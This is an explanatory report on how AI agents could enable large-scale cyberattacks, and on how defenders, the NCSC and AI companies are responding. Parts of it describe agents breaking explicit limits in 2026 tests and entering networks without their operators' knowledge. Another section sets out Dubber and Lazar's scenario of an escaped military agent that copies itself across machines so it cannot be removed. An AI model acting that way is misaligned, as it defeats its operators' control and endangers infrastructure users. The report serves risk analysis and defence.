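AI agents could wipe data on NotPetya's scale without a worm or the rare exploit that a fast worm needs. They could break into hundreds of organisations separately, through whatever weakness each one had, and then erase everything on the same day.

Waiting is risky for the attacker. If agents were hiding in 500 networks and each had a 1% chance per month of being found, the chance that all of them would stay hidden for a month would be under 1%. One discovery wouldn't necessarily expose the rest, since the agents could have used different methods, but it would give other organisations a reason to look.

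The harm also depends on how many victims need help at once. According to ITPro, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. Of these, 80 were nationally significant, or between one and two a week. If several hundred happened on one morning, most victims would have to rebuild without expert help, and those without offline backups might never get their data back.

If damage grew in proportion to size, an attack ten times the size of NotPetya would cost $100 billion. Such an attack seems possible, but it would require hundreds of successful intrusions that nobody noticed in time, and evading detection is one of AI agents' weaker skills.

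### Losing a whole sector

An attacker can disrupt a whole sector by attacking one company that the rest depend on. In February 2024, criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. They used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Many hospitals went unpaid for weeks, and the attack cost the parent company about $3 billion that year. In June 2024, another gang attacked a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospitals later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

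Both attacks did serious harm, but most care continued because staff went back to paper and telephones. A longer failure across several such companies would be much worse.

In 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated how much economic output would be lost if a cyberattack on a major payment system succeeded and disrupted businesses around the world. Across 107 countries over five years, the loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version of the scenario to $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. The United States would bear about $1.1 trillion of that average.

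World output was roughly $105 trillion in 2023, so $3.5 trillion is about 0.7% of five years' output. The average is close to the mildest figure. Even if the middle version had no weight, the extreme one could have a weight of at most about 9%.

This model describes what would follow a successful attack. It doesn't forecast whether one will happen or estimate how much AI raises the chances. Lloyd's also sells insurance against cyberattacks. The loss would depend heavily on how long payments stopped, and central banks could lend money in the meantime. An attack that secretly altered records might be harder to recover from than one that stopped payments, because banks would have to work out which balances were right before reopening.

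### Many physical disruptions at once

The attack on French supermarkets showed that one group can disrupt hundreds of sites in a night, though most of those sites needed little repair. For essential services, the time needed to restore each site matters as much as the number of sites hit:

sites out of action = sites disabled per day × days to restore each one

If attackers disable 20 pumping stations a day and each takes three days to restore, about 60 will be out of action at any time. If each takes three weeks, the figure rises to 420.

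*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI could disable systems faster than the victim can restore them, so that repairable damage would become permanent in practice. But to keep this up, the attackers would have to keep finding new targets or get back into repaired ones, and operators who saw other plants fail would start disconnecting their own.

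Industrial equipment is slow to restore. A company can reload many office computers from backups at the same time, but engineers often have to reprogram controllers one by one. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the US company Viasat, which had to ship replacements. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 German wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity.

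The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These attacks would most likely disrupt many poorly protected sites. They are much less likely to wreck equipment at all of them, because passive safety devices and differences between plants would make that difficult.

### A cyberattack mistaken for preparation for nuclear war

The worst outcome would be nuclear war, which an agent could help cause without gaining access to a nuclear weapon. Suppose a state sends agents into a rival's military networks during a crisis, and the rival finds one in a satellite ground station that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. Spying and sabotage need the same access, so the rival can't tell whether the agent is there to gather intelligence or to disable its warning system before a first strike. If the rival's leaders fear losing the ability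 to retaliate, they have a reason to act before that happens.

In 2018, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. In 2022, it again declined to rule out using them first, citing other countries' non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", as Bahrami and colleagues recount.

The rival might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders got into hundreds of US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Agents could make such mistakes more common. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, told agents to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the successful attacks, 55–80% of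 the agents' techniques matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. Intelligence agencies also have secret sources, so they would be harder to fool than these figures suggest.

The risk in any one crisis is probably low. States have spied on one another's networks for decades without starting a war, and no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a nuclear alert. Officers have also caught false alarms. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded by mistake made US screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked satellites and radars, found no missiles, and stood down within minutes. Better spying could also calm a crisis if it showed that the other side wasn't preparing to attack.

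Agents would increase the number of intrusions, though, and their operators may not know everything the agents have done. A government can normally call its rival and explain what its spies were looking for. But if an agent has entered the wrong network without the government's knowledge, the government may sincerely deny an intrusion that its rival can see.

### Dubber and Lazar's argument

Dubber and Lazar make the most explicit argument that autonomous cyberattacks could be catastrophic. They are concerned with "military AI cyber agents", which states would build as weapons and might then lose control of. The argument runs as follows:

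1. AI tools can already do most stages of an attack with little or no help. The remaining job is to combine them into a system that plans and runs a whole operation.
2. States will want such systems and will aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives them leverage. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government.
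3. Fear of falling behind will lead states to deploy these agents before they have tested them properly, which makes a loss of control more likely.
4. An escaped agent could copy itself and spread pieces of its model across many machines, so defenders could never be sure they had removed it. A rogue tank, by contrast, runs out of fuel.
5. An agent that nobody can remove, and that its makers designed to attack infrastructure, is therefore a credible path to catastrophe.

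They define a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end. Their conclusion holds even if the chance of harm is small, as long as the harm would be very large.

The claim about what AI can do has become much stronger since it was made in 2025. Autonomous decisions in the final stage were then considered the weakest link, but the Astra models have since chosen their own route to a goal through an entire simulated network.

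There is also evidence that states prepare attacks on infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It is less clear that such access is useful as a threat, because a state that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an opponent also helps the opponent block it, as Bahrami and colleagues point out. But a state can't deter opponents with an automatic retaliation system they don't know about.

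The incidents of 2026 support the concern about losing control, because agents broke explicit limits during tests by experienced companies. None of those agents kept running for long without its operators' computers. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model between distant machines would make it slow, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years. But defenders might not have to find every piece, because a piece of a model can't do anything unless enough of the others are online.

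The argument is weakest on the size of the harm. Its main figure is the more than $14 billion of damage that WannaCry and NotPetya together did without being able to adapt. That is a lot of money, but it is nowhere near the human cost of the tsunami. The paper gives good reasons to think a military agent could be hard to remove, but much less reason to think it could kill thousands of people at plants with manual controls and passive safety devices.

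Dubber and Lazar also argue that fragility is less of a problem for unsupervised agents on a network than for robots on a road, because network traffic follows fixed formats and leaves less to misinterpret. They doubt that defenders would notice such large files moving, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. A treaty banning the weapons would be hard to enforce, because a state can't show its exploits to inspectors without making them useless. Dubber and Lazar would rather limit the spread of these agents and invest in defence.

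### What cyberattacks achieved in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of what a strong state can do with cyberattacks. Russia had practised on Ukraine's grid for years. On the day of the invasion, it used more destructive malware than the world's other cyber powers typically use in a year, according to David Cattler and Daniel Black, who then worked at NATO.

The cyberattacks on Ukraine had modest results. The attack on Viasat disrupted Ukrainian military communications briefly, until the army switched to other methods. Bateman, who studied the first months of the war, concluded that physical attacks did "multiple orders of magnitude more damage" than cyberattacks. The most disruptive later cyberattack, in December 2023, cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator and its 24 million customers for several days. Cyberattacks on the power grid in 2015 and 2016 interrupted the supply for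 hours. In the spring of 2024, missiles and drones destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, half of what the country had needed at its peak the previous winter.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the limits came from the attackers rather than cyberspace itself, and that AI can therefore remove those limits. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security or build attack agents, but readers can check the argument against the likely causes of the limits.

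Of these causes, scarce labour is the one agents would do most to remove. Russia's shortage of skilled operators became apparent within weeks, and agents could have kept up the pace of attacks, as Vapor Panda's agents later did.

Agents would help less with tailoring an attack, which has to suit the particular software and equipment at the target. An agent can study an unfamiliar network quickly, so tailoring an attack on office computers should become much easier. But tailoring one to destroy a turbine still requires facts about the machinery and usually some way to rehearse the attack.

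AI agents would only partly solve the problem of fragile access. One software update can shut an intruder out just before a planned attack, and a destructive attack reveals the intruder even if it works. An agent could look for another way in or keep several open at once, but it would still be hard to guarantee military commanders a power cut at a set time. Bahrami and colleagues give one case where the timing worked, a brief power cut in Caracas as US forces entered Venezuela, but the opponent was much weaker than the US.

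Ukraine also had unusually good defenders, with help from foreign governments and technology companies, and AI wouldn't remove that advantage. Russia had missiles, a simpler way to destroy a power station. The comparison therefore suggests that agents won't soon replace physical weapons in war. It is less reassuring about criminals, who don't have missiles, and about peacetime, when a state may want to do damage without firing them.

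### Finding flaws with the same models

Defenders can use the models that attackers use, since looking for a flaw is the same work whoever does it. They also have some advantages, because they can read their own source code, test a suspected flaw on a copy without worrying about setting off alarms, and protect every user with one fix. The AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help detect and investigate attacks and automate the response.

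The largest public trial is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Within about a month of the launch, the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports.

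Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mythos rated 6,202 of its first 23,019 findings as serious. Anthropic and outside specialists checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

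Fixes came much more slowly:

| Date | Findings in open-source projects | Recorded as fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) |
| September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

The May count of fixes comes from The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The later figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Between the last two counts, Anthropic added about 1,300 findings a week and recorded fewer than two fixes a week.

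*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the number of fixes from the whole project, which can't be right because Mozilla alone fixed 271. The 217 figure covers only fixes in Anthropic's public record of its own reports, and that record may be missing some because Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September. Still, the gap between 217 and 37,966 is far too large for missing entries to explain all of it.

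### Why repair takes longer

Other steps in fixing a software flaw often take longer than writing the new code. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly patched 43 of them.

People still have to check that each reported flaw is real, that nobody has reported it already and that the fix won't break anything else. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, almost eight times the number of fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and that the serious flaws they do fix take about two weeks on average.

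After a fix is published, every user has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. NCSC New Zealand warns that AI is shortening the time they need to do this. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used almost two months before the attack, which still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to expect a rush of fixes for problems that have built up over decades.

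Hospitals and utilities will probably be the slowest to update their software. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to change the software in a scanner, and can't easily spare the scanner for a day. A water company may have to stop its pumps to update the controllers, some of which may come from a firm that no longer exists. These organisations also have little money for security. Just Security notes that criminals have long targeted local hospitals, schools and small businesses because they can't afford the best defences.

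AI will probably help defenders most with popular, well-maintained software such as Firefox, where a few paid engineers can protect millions of people. Attackers will probably gain most against old equipment and one-off systems that nobody is paid to maintain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Many of these arguments can be true at once because they apply to different systems.

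CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggests that the rising cost of running the best models may help attackers, who need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* is more optimistic, but predicts that AI will transform defence only if governments and companies coordinate and act.

### Agents against active defenders

The AISI ranges described earlier had nobody defending them, so Csernatoni and Pawlak are probably mistaken when they write that Mythos Preview struggled against an actively defended network in AISI's tests.

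Balassone and colleagues did include a defender. In each of 20 experiments, the defending AI agent had 30 minutes to secure a simulated network before an attacking agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was given a way in. The defender could change passwords, block connections and isolate machines. The two agents then competed for about five and a half hours.

| Network | Attacker succeeded | Defender held out or neither won | Time an attacker needed with no defender |
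| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 hours |
| Military | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | about 48 hours |

On the company network, the attackers took over 2 to 12 machines per run. In eight of the ten runs, they also took control of the defender's management software, so a security tool with wide access can become a liability.

The military result is less encouraging than it looks, because an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours on that network and probably would not have finished in five and a half hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues say that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of Opus 4.6, which is much weaker than the Astra models. The network's layout seems to have mattered more than the defender, since changing the defender's model did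 not change who won.

In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, adding an AI defender cut attackers' success by between 0% and 55%. Their company, Alias Robotics, sells one of the defending models, and none of these tests included a human security team. The results are early evidence that an AI defender can help but can't make up for a badly arranged network.

### The NCSC's advice

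The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced the Zero Energy results. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. The practical measures it recommended are mostly familiar, and Haigh said the new part was the urgency, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

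Each measure strengthens a different barrier. All of those below come from the NCSC except manual operation, which Dubber and Lazar recommend.

| Measure | What it makes harder for an agent | What it doesn't solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need it, and put the rest behind a secure login | Finding a way in | Stolen logins and compromised suppliers |
| Fix flaws within hours | Using newly published flaws | Zero-days |
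| Use passkeys and protect administrators' accounts | Using stolen passwords and moving between machines | Flaws in the software itself |
| Monitor continuously | Staying long enough to reach the goal | Alerts that nobody acts on |
| Be able to isolate affected systems | Spreading, for example from office to plant | Damage already done |
| Keep tested backups and rehearse recovery | Destroying data for good | Data already stolen |
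| Keep manual controls and people who can use them | Keeping a service stopped | Sites too numerous to visit |

Passkeys replace a password with a digital key stored on a person's phone or computer, so there is no password to steal.

Fixing flaws within hours can conflict with other safety measures. NotPetya arrived as a software update, so the companies that installed it fastest were hit first. A hurried change to a pump controller could also cut off the water, even if no one attacked it. It makes sense for a water company to update its public website within hours, but to test changes to its pumps first and keep them off the internet in the meantime. The NCSC says that until an organisation can replace or disconnect an internet-facing system it can't fix or monitor, it should assume that an attacker may already be inside.

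Recovery deserves particular attention because it helps against every attack that could cause large-scale harm by stopping a service. If the water company can restore a pumping station in one day instead of three, the same rate of attack leaves a third as many stations out of action at any one time. Faster recovery helps whether the attacker is a person or an agent, and whether or not anyone knew about the flaw beforehand.

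The NCSC expects AI defenders eventually to become the best protection against attacks by AI agents, but says such programmes will take time to mature. In the meantime, it recommends basic measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the NCSC's November guidance.

### How long restricted access lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI try to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their strongest hacking models. Limits that are too broad also hinder defenders, because a request to test an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers vetted defenders two levels of access, but the lower level makes almost no difference for advanced work. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, the version for the lower level answered 2%, and the specialised model for the higher level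 answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

Governments can also interrupt defenders' access to AI models. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A hospital that relied on either model to monitor its network could have lost access without warning.

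Restricting one company's model doesn't stop others from building similar ones. RUSI points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and to a flaw-finding system from China's 360 Digital Security Group. Open-weight models will probably catch up with the Astra models in 2027, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Attackers have also robbed banks with much weaker models.

A head start of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its browser before outsiders had a comparable model. The volunteers behind a small open-source project may spend the same months sorting bug reports, and a water company may not hear about a flaw until its supplier releases a fix.

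Firms that manage many customers' systems could help small organisations, since one firm could install a fix at hundreds of schools or clinics in a day. But the firm would need wide access to all of their systems, and an attacker could exploit that access, as one did with a single stolen ConnectWise credential.
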